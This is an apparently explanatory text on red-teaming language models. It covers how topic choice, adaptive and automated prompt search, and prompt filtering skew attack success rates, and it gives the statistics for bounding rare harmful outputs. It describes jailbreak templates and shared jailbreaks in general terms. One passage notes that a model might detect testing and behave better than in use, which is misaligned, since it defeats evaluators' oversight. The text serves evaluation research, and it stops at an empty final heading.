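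## How red teams select prompts and what their success rate measures

People select a red team's prompts several times before the team calculates an attack success rate. Someone chooses the topics and recruits the testers, the testers drop approaches that aren't working, and someone else decides which prompts to keep for the next model. Most of these choices raise the success rate above the rate of harmful outputs in deployment, but some lower it and a few can do either.

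### Topics and testers

A red team's choice of topics both raises and lowers its success rate. A team looking for weapon instructions sends far more requests about weapons than the public does, which raises the rate. Harms that nobody thought to look for add nothing to the rate, however often users encounter them.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe one of the first large red-team exercises, which was run at Anthropic. The researchers asked crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and suggested a few topics. Among the 38,961 attacks, the researchers saw none that asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included Python. When the researchers informally attacked the models, they found a type of successful attack that was missing from the crowdworkers' data.

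Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, measured how much the instructions affect the success of attacks. They took the instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave the 45 versions to an attacking model, which made 22,500 attacks on five target models. Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and changing the target model shifted them by 1.31. If the success rate started at 17%, those factors would raise it to about 20% and 21%. The kind of harm mattered nearly as much as the target model, though a more varied set of models would probably have widened the gap. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms left out of its instructions.

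The choice of testers can also raise or lower the success rate. Testers try harder than the public to make a model fail, but they may know less than a determined attacker. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-team datasets. All had a background in computer science, 15 were PhD students, and none reported working with experts from other fields on red teaming. Only three came from industry, so company teams may be more mixed.

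A few testers can dominate the result. About 50 of Ganguli and colleagues' 324 crowdworkers made about 80% of the attacks, and the testers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful. If the busiest 50 succeeded 40% of the time and everyone else 15%, the overall rate would be the same 35%, but the average tester's success rate would be only 19%. Most of the crowdworkers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, which gave them a reason to work quickly, and some saved time by filling in the same template with different words. Careless attacks like these probably lower the success rate.

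### Searching for prompts that work

A tester who reads the model's reply and adjusts the next prompt usually succeeds more often than one who sends prompts written in advance. Ganguli and colleagues made the search faster by showing testers two replies at every turn and asking them to pick the more harmful one. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of being harmful, a user who saw one reply at each of four turns would have a 3.9% chance of seeing a harmful one, while a tester who saw two at each turn would have a 7.7% chance.

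How much adaptation changes the reported success rate also depends on whether the rate is per prompt or per campaign. A tester who succeeds on the twentieth prompt and then stops has a success rate of 5% per prompt and 100% per campaign. In its tests of GPT-6 Astra against attackers that adapt over several turns, OpenAI reports how often the model withstands all of n attempts, for different values of n, rather than a single figure.

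Programs can search for prompts much faster than people. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one language model to write questions for a chatbot and another to grade the replies. At first, the question writer continued a list of questions to ask someone. Of half a million questions, 3.7% drew an offensive reply. They then trained the question writer on the questions that had worked, and afterward by rewarding it whenever the grader classified a reply as offensive. A penalty limited how far it drifted from its earlier questions.

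With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" The chatbot and the grader hadn't changed. The rate was higher because the search had found a kind of question that worked and repeated it. Neither the 40% nor the 3.7% estimates a deployed rate, since even the 3.7% depends on what one language model generates as small talk.

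Researchers also choose between search methods, often before they report any success rate. Feffer and colleagues first sent their attacking model's prompts as written. When these failed, they refined the prompts with a program and published the success rates of the refined versions. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) tried ten additions to an attack-writing model's instructions and kept the one with the highest average success rate.

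Picking the best of ten versions can overstate even that version's own success rate. Suppose all ten truly succeed 20% of the time, and a team tests each with 100 independent attacks. The best score would be about 26% by chance alone. Retesting that version on fresh attacks would remove this error, but the result would still describe optimized attacks.

### Keeping, discarding and reusing prompts

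Some teams keep only the prompts that worked. One researcher whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed kept only those that had drawn a harmful reply, according to an automated grader. This makes the success rate 100% by construction. If the team then runs the surviving prompts again, the rate will usually drop, because some of them worked the first time by luck. Here is an invented pool of 10,000 prompts:

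| Elicitation probability | Prompts | Successes on first run | Successes when rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 99 | 1 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| All | 10,000 | 149 | 26 |

The success rate is 1.5% in the original pool and 17% when the team reruns the 149 prompts it kept. Rerunning the prompts removes the effect of luck from the measured rate, but the kept prompts still produce harmful outputs much more often than the pool they came from.

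A drop like this may have occurred in *SocialHarmBench* (2025), a set of socially harmful requests. Its developers looked for prompts that worked against leading chatbots and removed duplicates. When they retested the remaining prompts, fewer than 10% succeeded. Luck on the first run could explain part of this drop, but so could changes in the models or the grading.

Removing duplicates can move the success rate in either direction. *Chain of Risk* (2026) combined prompts from seven public collections and removed repeats and lightly edited copies, so that no single style of attack would count too heavily. That makes sense for studying how a model fails, but if hundreds of people copy a prompt that works, the deployed rate should count each use.

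Suppose 400 of the running example's 1,000 daily attackers paste in the same prompt, which works 10% of the time. The other 600 each write their own, and these work one time in 60. Together they cause the usual 50 failures, a success rate of 5%. After removing duplicates, an evaluator would have 601 prompts with an average success rate of 1.7%. If the repeated prompt had never worked, removing the copies would have raised the rate instead. *Chain of Risk* also dropped every prompt that wasn't in English, so its sample couldn't include failures in other languages.

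Building a fixed test set from past failures raises the measured failure rate for the model that produced them and tends to lower it for later models. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on a different, randomly chosen 1% of prompts. On a test set made of the older model's failures, the older model fails every time and the newer one fails 1% of the time, so the newer model looks a hundred times safer.

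This matters when comparing generations of real models. One of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra used a fixed set of attacks that programs had written to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI points out that those earlier models should therefore be expected to score lower. Astra's lead may come partly from how the set was built and partly from real improvement.

Fixed sets also become less informative as developers learn to build models that pass them. OpenAI noted in its GPT-5 report that recent models were nearly perfect on an older set of forbidden requests, so the set was no longer a useful measure of progress.

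### Why a clean result sets no limit elsewhere

Suppose a red team finds no failures at all. The argument that this puts no limit on the deployed rate has three premises:

1. The test result is evidence about the mix of prompts that the red team drew from.
2. The deployed rate is an average over a different mix, which users determine.
3. A model can fail on prompts that are common in use and rare or absent in the tests.

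A clean test result is therefore compatible with any failure rate in deployment, unless something links the mix of test prompts to the mix of prompts in use. Kaur gives the example of a model that passes its tests and fails constantly in use. Suppose such a model fails on every prompt of one kind and on no others, and that kind makes up one in a million test prompts but 99% of prompts in use. A test of 1,000 prompts would find no failures 99.9% of the time, yet the model would fail in 99% of real uses.

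Suppose 1% of a deployed model's conversations are in a language that the red-team test leaves out, and the model fails in half of them. Its failure rate in deployment is then at least 0.5%, but adding more tests in the languages already covered will never reveal this.

One possible link is a limit on how different the two mixes are. Let T(x) be the share of test prompts that are prompt x, and D(x) its share of prompts in use. With p(x) as the elicitation probability, the two rates are:

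test rate = sum of T(x) × p(x)

deployed rate = sum of D(x) × p(x)

If no prompt is more than M times as common in deployment as in the tests, each term in the second sum is at most M times the matching term in the first. The deployed rate therefore can't exceed M times the test rate.

No such M exists for a red team that sends only attacks, because ordinary requests make up 99.89% of the running example's traffic and none of the red team's tests. One does exist for a random sample with equal numbers from the three groups, which has a failure rate of 1.7%. Ordinary requests are about three times as common in use as in that sample, and no other group has a higher ratio, so M is 3 and the deployed rate is at most 5.2%. This limit is valid but more than 7,000 times the true rate.

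A model that withstands a red team's skilled attackers should also withstand everybody else, provided that no other group of users triggers the failure more often than the red team does. This linking assumption may well be true for something like weapon instructions, which few people get by accident.

Perez and colleagues' results show how that assumption can fail. In their first round, 3.7% of questions drew an offensive reply, but only 2.3% of the questions were themselves offensive. On those figures, more than a third of the offensive replies must have followed inoffensive questions, and a red team that sent only offensive questions would have missed them.

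### Attack benchmarks and real conversations

Kaur also measured how closely two popular collections of attack prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble real use, by comparing them with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots. One measure scored texts by the words they shared, giving rarer words more weight. The other used a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists, and then compared the lists.

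| Average similarity | Shared words | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Among benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Combining AdvBench and HarmBench wouldn't fix this mismatch. On two other measures, they were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

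Kaur acknowledges that these results apply only to ordinary use. The chat logs can't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, and a good attack benchmark should look different from ordinary conversation. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

Text similarity is also an indirect measure of how likely a prompt is to make the model fail. Two prompts can mean almost the same thing but have very different chances of producing a harmful output, as the reworded requests to Phi-4 showed.

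A red team's success rate can be far too low as well as far too high. Suppose the developer in the running example repairs every weakness the red team found, so the success rate of the 1,000 old attacks falls to zero. Suppose the repaired model also has a new fault that causes a harmful output in one of every 10,000 ordinary requests. The service would then have about 999 failures a day from this fault alone, fourteen times the original total.

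### What attackers do after release

A red team has little time to study a model before release. Afterward, a much larger group of people can try attacks, see what works and tell each other. For example, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after users got it to send racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Perez and colleagues quote the company's admission that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

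People share attacks on chatbots often enough that researchers study the practice. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed one person who took up red teaming after seeing Reddit users post conversations in which ChatGPT gave detailed answers about robbery. Another interviewee collected posts from an online forum where anonymous users discussed how to get round a chatbot's limits. A third, who had organized red-team competitions, said no set of attacks could ever be called representative because it is "kind of a moving target".

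These accounts show that attackers share what works, but not how quickly this changes the deployed rate. Suppose that, in the running example, a successful attack spreads online, the number of attacks rises from 1,000 to 5,000 a day, and their success rate rises from 5% to 40%. The service would then have about 2,021 failures a day instead of 71, making its deployed rate about 28 times as high. If the developer fixed the problem after three days, the average for a 30-day month would still be nearly four times the usual rate.

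Developers adapt too, which can push the deployed rate back down. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and it adds classifiers that its jailbreak tests leave out, so those tests could overstate how often attacks succeed against the finished product. How long a successful attack keeps working also depends on how quickly the developer notices it, which pre-release red-team results don't measure.

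### Finding faults and measuring reliability

Software engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. Musa (1993), in *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering*, recommended writing an operational profile, which lists the operations a program performs and how often users need each one. If testers choose their tests at random in the same proportions, the share that fail estimates how often the program fails in use. The simplest operational profile for the running example would be 99.89% ordinary requests, 0.1% plain harmful requests and 0.01% attacks.

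Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, called this operational testing and contrasted it with debug testing, in which testers look for faults so that programmers can fix them. Debug testing doesn't provide a sound estimate of how reliable the program is afterward, but it may improve reliability more. Frankl and colleagues compared how well a program works after programmers fix everything each method reveals, and found that either method could produce the more reliable program.

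Red teaming is debug testing, which looks for failures so that developers can fix them. In the running example, if a red team led the developer to fix every weakness that attackers use, this would prevent 50 of the 71 daily failures. A random sample of 100,000 conversations supports an estimate of the deployed rate, but on average it would contain less than one failure to fix.

One successful attack proves that a model can fail, provided the output is actually harmful. Some outputs may only look harmful, such as the private addresses that Ganguli and colleagues' testers got from the models, some of which appeared to be made up. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming can also find problems nobody had thought to look for.

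Red teaming can show where a model is weak. When Ganguli and colleagues grouped their attacks by content, requests for advice on committing violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to get offensive language. Perez and colleagues traced some offensive replies to jokes that the chatbot had repeated from its training data, so the developers knew what to remove.

A red team can also check whether a repair worked, as OpenAI does by testing new models on jailbreaks from earlier rounds. The number of repetitions needed depends on how often the attack used to succeed. If it worked half the time before the repair, 20 failures in a row are convincing, because an unrepaired model would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of resisting all 20 attempts. If it worked 1% of the time, that chance would be 82%. Even a convincing result applies only to the exact prompt tested, so the team also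 has to try new wordings to find out whether the developer fixed the underlying weakness.

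## How many tests a claim about a rare output needs

The same calculation gives the number of tests needed to support a claim about the deployed rate and the number of repeated attempts needed to confirm a repair. It is simplest when the tests are conversations drawn at random from deployed use, their results are independent, and the grader makes no mistakes.

### When every test passes

As with n uses of the model, n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the deployed rate. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs enough tests to bring that probability down to 5%:

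n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p.

| True rate | Tests for a 95% chance of a failure | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

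At the running example's rate of 7.1 failures per million conversations, an evaluator needs about 422,000 conversations, roughly an hour of the service's traffic, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

The equation also works in reverse. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests would be less than 5%, so 3/n is a 95% upper confidence bound after n tests without a failure. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought to doctors' attention in their 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who read about a complication rate of zero in more than 30 patients. Kaur applies it to AdvBench, a set of 520 attack prompts. If a model answers none of them harmfully, the upper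 bound on its rate of harmful answers to prompts like AdvBench's is 0.57%, or one in 174.

The 95% means that if many evaluators tested models and calculated bounds this way, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true rates. It does not mean that one particular model's rate has a 95% probability of being below its bound. That probability would also depend on what people knew about the model before the test.

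An upper bound makes a poor estimate. In the running example, testing 1,000 random conversations and finding no failures would give a 95% upper bound of 0.3%. Multiplying this by 10 million conversations a day gives 30,000 daily failures, over 400 times the true 71. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious 95% bounds can cause this problem when people use them in further calculations.

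*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several bounds gives an even more pessimistic result. Suppose a service has ten equally common kinds of request, and an evaluator runs 1,000 random tests of each without a failure. The bound for each kind is 0.3%, so averaging them gives 0.3% for the whole service. Treating the tests as one sample of 10,000 gives an equally valid bound of 0.03%.

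### When some tests fail

The Clopper-Pearson method extends the rule of three to tests with failures. If k of n tests fail, the upper bound is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would have had exactly a 5% chance:

sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. With k = 0 the sum is (1 − p)^n, so the rule of three is a special case. Statistical software solves the equation for other values of k. When failures are rare, the answer is close to a fixed number divided by n.

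| Failures in n tests | 95% upper bound | Bound divided by observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | – |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 2.6 |
| 10 | 17/n | 1.7 |
| 50 | 63/n | 1.3 |

Statisticians call the method exact because it uses these binomial probabilities instead of approximating them with a bell curve. The usual bell-curve formula puts the margin of error at 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed rate. If the test finds no failures, r and the margin are both zero, which would wrongly imply that the model never fails. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes how emergency doctors were advised for this reason to use exact intervals or the rule of three.

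A sample just large enough to catch a failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate. In the running example, 422,000 random conversations contain three failures on average. An evaluator who found exactly three would correctly estimate 7.1 per million, but the 95% interval would run from 1.5 to 21 per million. Its upper limit is higher than the one-sided bound of 18 because a two-sided interval splits the 5% risk of error between its two limits. With no failures, the two-sided interval runs from zero to 3.7/n. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that getting a lower limit above zero can take a very large number of samples when the true rate is small.

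These calculations assume that the evaluator chose the number of tests in advance. Suppose a developer wants to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, and the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. If the first 2,995 tests are clean, the developer stops and makes the claim. If there has been one failure, the developer continues to about 4,740 tests, where a single failure would still give a low enough bound. If there has been a second failure by then, the developer continues to about 6,290, where two failures would. Each check alone has a 5% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one of the three passes is about 9%, and further checks would raise it.

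*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The bound stays valid whenever the developer decides to stop testing. The method imagines a gambler who bets, at each test, that new kinds of failure appear less often than some rate u. If they appear at rate u or more, the gambler can't expect to profit, so large winnings are evidence that the true rate is below u. On records of real coding sessions with AI agents, the method gave tighter bounds than a standard alternative that corrected for repeated checking. The bound may suit a developer who fixes each failure as it appears, but it doesn't limit how often the known kinds of failure will occur.

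### Comparing two models

Showing that a new model fails half as often as an old one takes far more tests than putting a bound on either model's failure rate. Kaur calculates that if the old model fails 1% of the time and the new one 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 3,679 tests of each for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A result is significant here if two equally risky models would show a gap that large in the new model's favor at most 5% of the time. If the evaluator also wants to test whether the new model is worse, the number rises to about 4,670 tests of each.

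Both models' failure counts vary by chance. With 3,679 tests, the old model would fail about 37 times on average and the new one about 18 times, and the average gap, calculated before rounding, is about 18. The standard deviation of the gap is about √(37 + 18), or 7.4. A significant result requires a gap of at least 1.64 standard deviations, or about 12. When the average gap is 18, the observed gap will be at least that large four times in five.

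For rarer failures, detecting that an update has halved the failure rate takes about 37/p tests of each model, where p is the old model's rate. That is 37,000 tests per model at 1 in 1,000 and 37 million at 1 in a million. For the running example, a developer would need about 5.2 million random conversations from each version. Smaller improvements take more tests to detect. If an update cut a 1% failure rate by a tenth, detecting the change would take about 116,000 tests per model.

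A benchmark can therefore be large enough to bound one model's failure rate but too small to compare two models. AdvBench has 520 prompts, more than the 299 needed to rule out a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence when no test produces a harmful output. But in Kaur's simulations, a test of that size had only a 22.6% chance of detecting the difference between a model that failed 1% of the time and one that failed 0.5% of the time. With HarmBench's 400 prompts, the chance was 18.7%.

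### The size of the service

None of these formulas contains the size of the population, because it hardly affects the precision of a random sample. Its exact effect is easy to calculate. When an evaluator draws n conversations from a population of N without drawing any twice, the typical error shrinks by a factor called the finite population correction:

√((N − n) / (N − 1))

Here is its effect on 1,000 random tests. The third column assumes that 5% of them failed, and the fourth that none did.

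| Population | Correction | Margin of error around 5% | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.949 | ±1.28 points | 0.28% |
| 1 million | 0.9995 | ±1.35 points | 0.30% |
| 10 billion | 1.0000 | ±1.35 points | 0.30% |

In the first row, the sample is a tenth of the population, which makes the result about 5% more precise. In the last row, the sample is one ten-millionth of the population, and the result is almost as precise as in the middle row.

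The correction reaches zero when the evaluator examines every conversation in the log, because nothing about the log is left to estimate. It applies only to logged conversations, so the evaluator should leave it out of any claim about next month's conversations.

### Tests that resemble each other

Red-team prompts are rarely independent. A team might write 40 templates, such as a role-play in which the model is a chemistry teacher, and insert 25 topics into each to make 1,000 prompts. If the role-play produces a harmful output for one topic, it will probably do so for others, so the 25 results provide less information than 25 independent tests would.

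Suppose each template supplies m results, each result has variance v, and any two results from the same template have correlation ρ. The variance of their total is the sum of the m variances and the m(m − 1) covariances, each of which is ρv. This comes to mv × (1 + (m − 1)ρ), while independent results would give mv. The ratio is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of tests divided by the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that ρ is the share of total variance that lies between clusters (here, templates), and that confidence intervals widen by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

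With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The team's 1,000 prompts then give as much information as about 294 independent ones, and its intervals should be 1.8 times as wide as those that assume independence. If ρ were 1, every template would work always or never, and the 1,000 prompts would give only as much information as 40 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for estimating the correct margin of error from the scores anywhere between these extremes.

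Measured correlations are often well above 0.1. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when AI models name individual people, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, generated about 45 questions from each of its rules. The correlation within rules was about 0.90 and the design effect about 40, so its several thousand questions had an effective sample size of roughly 130. For a model that got 75% right, accounting for the correlation widened the margin of error from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5, and the three leading models became too close to rank.

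*Who Gets Named* points out that when every model answers the same prompts, the clustering makes comparisons between the models more precise, because a difficult prompt is difficult for all of them. An evaluator comparing two models should therefore give both the same prompts and pair the results by prompt in the analysis.

Clustering makes a result of zero harmful outputs less informative, but how much less depends on the method of calculation. If none of the team's 1,000 prompts produces a harmful output, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.30% on the rate. Using the effective sample size of 294 instead raises the bound to 1.0%, but Kaur cautions that this is only a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each template have its own rate of harmful outputs and describes how those rates vary. With the same ρ of 0.1, that model gives a bound of about 0.61%.

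The team can't estimate ρ from a clean test, because all the results are identical. It has to take ρ from an earlier test that had some successes, or assume a high value to be safe. In the worst case, where ρ is 1, the bound is 7.2%.

Different attacks can overlap too. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) breaks each jailbreak into its component tricks, ignores those that all of them share, and measures how many of the rest any two have in common. It then uses this overlap in place of ρ. Twenty equally weighted jailbreaks with an overlap of 0.5 between every pair would count as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9 attacks. This assumes that jailbreaks built from the same tricks tend to succeed on the same models, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

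### How much a result should change anyone's mind

Kaur also measures how strongly a test result favors one hypothesis about a model over another. The hypotheses are that the model fails at some rate p, or at half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, and it is the factor by which the result should change a person's odds. For a clean result, dividing the probability for the safer model by that for the riskier one gives:

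((1 − p/2) / (1 − p))^n

Seeing no failures in 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the model's failure rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should afterward be about 93% confident in the lower one. For exactly one failure, the ratio drops to about 7, because the riskier model is twice as likely to fail on any given prompt.

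| Rates compared | After no failures in 520 tests | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 14 to 1 for the safer | 6.8 to 1 for the safer |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the safer | 1.8 to 1 for the safer |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the safer | 1.5 to 1 for the riskier |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the safer | 1.9 to 1 for the riskier |

Kaur's main result is that at a 1% rate, a clean result is 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. This is correct, but readers can easily miss that both results favor the safer model. A model with a 1% failure rate would fail 5.2 times on average in 520 tests, so even one failure is fewer than expected.

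A clean result and one failure are equally strong evidence in opposite directions at a rate of about 1 in 750. At lower rates, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, and for very rare harms a clean result provides almost no evidence.

The same ratios show how many tests a decision requires. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is safe and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs a ratio of 100 to 1 before approving a release. Reaching it takes 915 clean tests when distinguishing a rate of 1% from 0.5%, but 92,097 when distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005%.

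### What a clean campaign is worth

Counting an adaptive campaign as one trial greatly changes the upper bound. Suppose ten testers send 100 prompts each, adapting as they go, and none succeeds. If all 1,000 prompts were treated as independent, the upper bound on the chance that another prompt would succeed would be 0.3%. Counting the same tests as ten campaigns gives an upper bound of 26% on the chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed.

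Ten clean campaigns can still be strong evidence that a model is acceptable if such campaigns usually succeed against unsafe models. For campaigns, Kaur replaces the two failure rates with the chances that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. If these chances are 90% and 10%, a clean campaign is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If the failure rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, getting the same ratio from independent prompts would take about 4,400 of them, all clean.

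If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, a clean result is only 1.5 times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. Five independent clean results are 7.6 times as likely. If a team's campaigns succeed 5% of the time against unsafe models and 1% of the time against acceptable ones, the ratio for one clean result is 1.04. A clean report from that team is little evidence that a model is acceptable, even if its testers sent thousands of prompts.

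To measure the first of these chances, a team needs a positive control, a model that it knows has the weakness. If the team can't break the control, it learns little from failing to break the new model. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their procedures succeed against them. A control can also mislead the team if the new model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than it would in use.

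### Older arguments about very high reliability

Engineers reached similar limits when testing aircraft and nuclear software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

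Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem. Each repair changes the program, so the tester has to extrapolate from past improvements or start counting again. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures for a military-style command and control system. Total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them prevents fewer failures.

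Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards can reduce the number of tests needed, but only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 1 in 1,000 attacks, and a filter misses 1 in 1,000 harmful replies in a separate test. If the two fail independently, one attack in a million gets through. But a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get the reply past the filter. If the filter misses every harmful reply to these attacks, the combined rate is 1 in 1,000.

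Butler and Finelli object to assuming that failures are independent in systems that run several versions of a program and take a vote. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program, run on a million inputs, failed together much more often than independence predicts. The only sure way to learn how often safeguards fail together is to test them together, which doesn't reduce the number of tests needed.

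One way language models are easier to test than flight software is that a developer can run thousands of conversations at once. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but quickly in testing. A large company can afford the 422,000 conversations in the running example. A claim of one failure in a billion conversations would need about 3 billion conversations without a failure, and few companies could grade that many.

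### Using evidence from before the test

The rule of three leaves out what people knew before the test. Bayesian methods include this knowledge by starting with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updating it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini use a prior that represents near-ignorance and find that a system that has run for some time without failure has a 50% chance of running that long again without one. In the running example, someone who starts with that prior and sees a million clean conversations should conclude that there is a 9% chance that the next 10 million, a single day's traffic, will all be clean.

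A stronger prior gives a stronger conclusion, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior. In one of their examples, an engineer tests a system for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. Under the priors they tried, the engineer must have given it at least a 46% chance of lasting that long before the test began.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show how a limited amount of prior knowledge can reduce the testing needed without a full prior. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the system meets an ambitious goal, a failure rate of at most ε. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favorable result. For a clean test, that prior puts probability θ on exactly ε and the rest just above b, the rate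 the assessor wants to rule out. Reaching 95% confidence then takes this many clean tests:

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / ln((1 − ε)/(1 − b))

The 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. Zhao and colleagues use the method to calculate how many miles self-driving cars must drive without a death to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The standard calculation gives 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, but one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

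The same formula works for conversations. Suppose a developer's goal was a rate of 1 in 10 million, and it now wants to claim a rate of at most 1 in 100,000. Without a prior, it needs about 300,000 tests with no harmful output.

| Confidence beforehand that the model meets the goal | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 519,000 |
| 50% | 297,000 |
| 86% | 116,000 |
| 90% | 75,000 |

The 86% comes from a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use for a developer's track record. If n earlier products all met their goals, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 6/7 after five successes. This assumes that the new product resembles the earlier ones and that someone confirmed the earlier ones met their goals. Both assumptions are doubtful for a language model with new abilities.

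Using a prior to reduce the number of tests is safe only if the prior is justified. A model that fails once in 100,000 conversations has a 47% chance of passing 75,000 tests in a row, compared with 5% for the standard 300,000. A prior can also increase the amount of testing needed once failures occur. After 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 79 billion miles of driving to support a claim, even for an assessor who started out 90% confident, while a standard uniform prior requires 6.4 billion.

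Evidence about an old version carries over to a new one only if the assessor is nearly certain that the new one is no worse. In the same car example, suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs another 19 million with the new one. One who is 80% sure needs another 170 million, more than the old version needed.

Doubts about whether tests are independent can also undermine these calculations. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) study software whose failures may come in clusters. They find that a system with no failures can deserve less confidence than one with a few. A long run without failures could mean that failures are rare, or that they come in bursts and none has started yet, while a few isolated failures are evidence against bursts. For a chatbot,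 a week's sample with no failures can't rule out a later burst when users share a jailbreak.

One response is to release a system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a proposal to limit the use of self-driving cars at first and expand it as evidence of safe operation builds up. Releasing a language model this way would also provide real conversations to sample, though early users might attack the model less than later ones.

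Faster computers have made large tests more practical since the 1990s. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that once engineers can simulate very extensive testing, the main doubts shift to the test equipment and the method for judging whether each result was correct. In the running example, a person would need about 7,000 hours to review 422,000 conversations at one minute each, so an evaluator would probably use an automated grader. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000 would report about 42 false failures alongside the three real ones.

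## Correcting for mistakes in judging outputs

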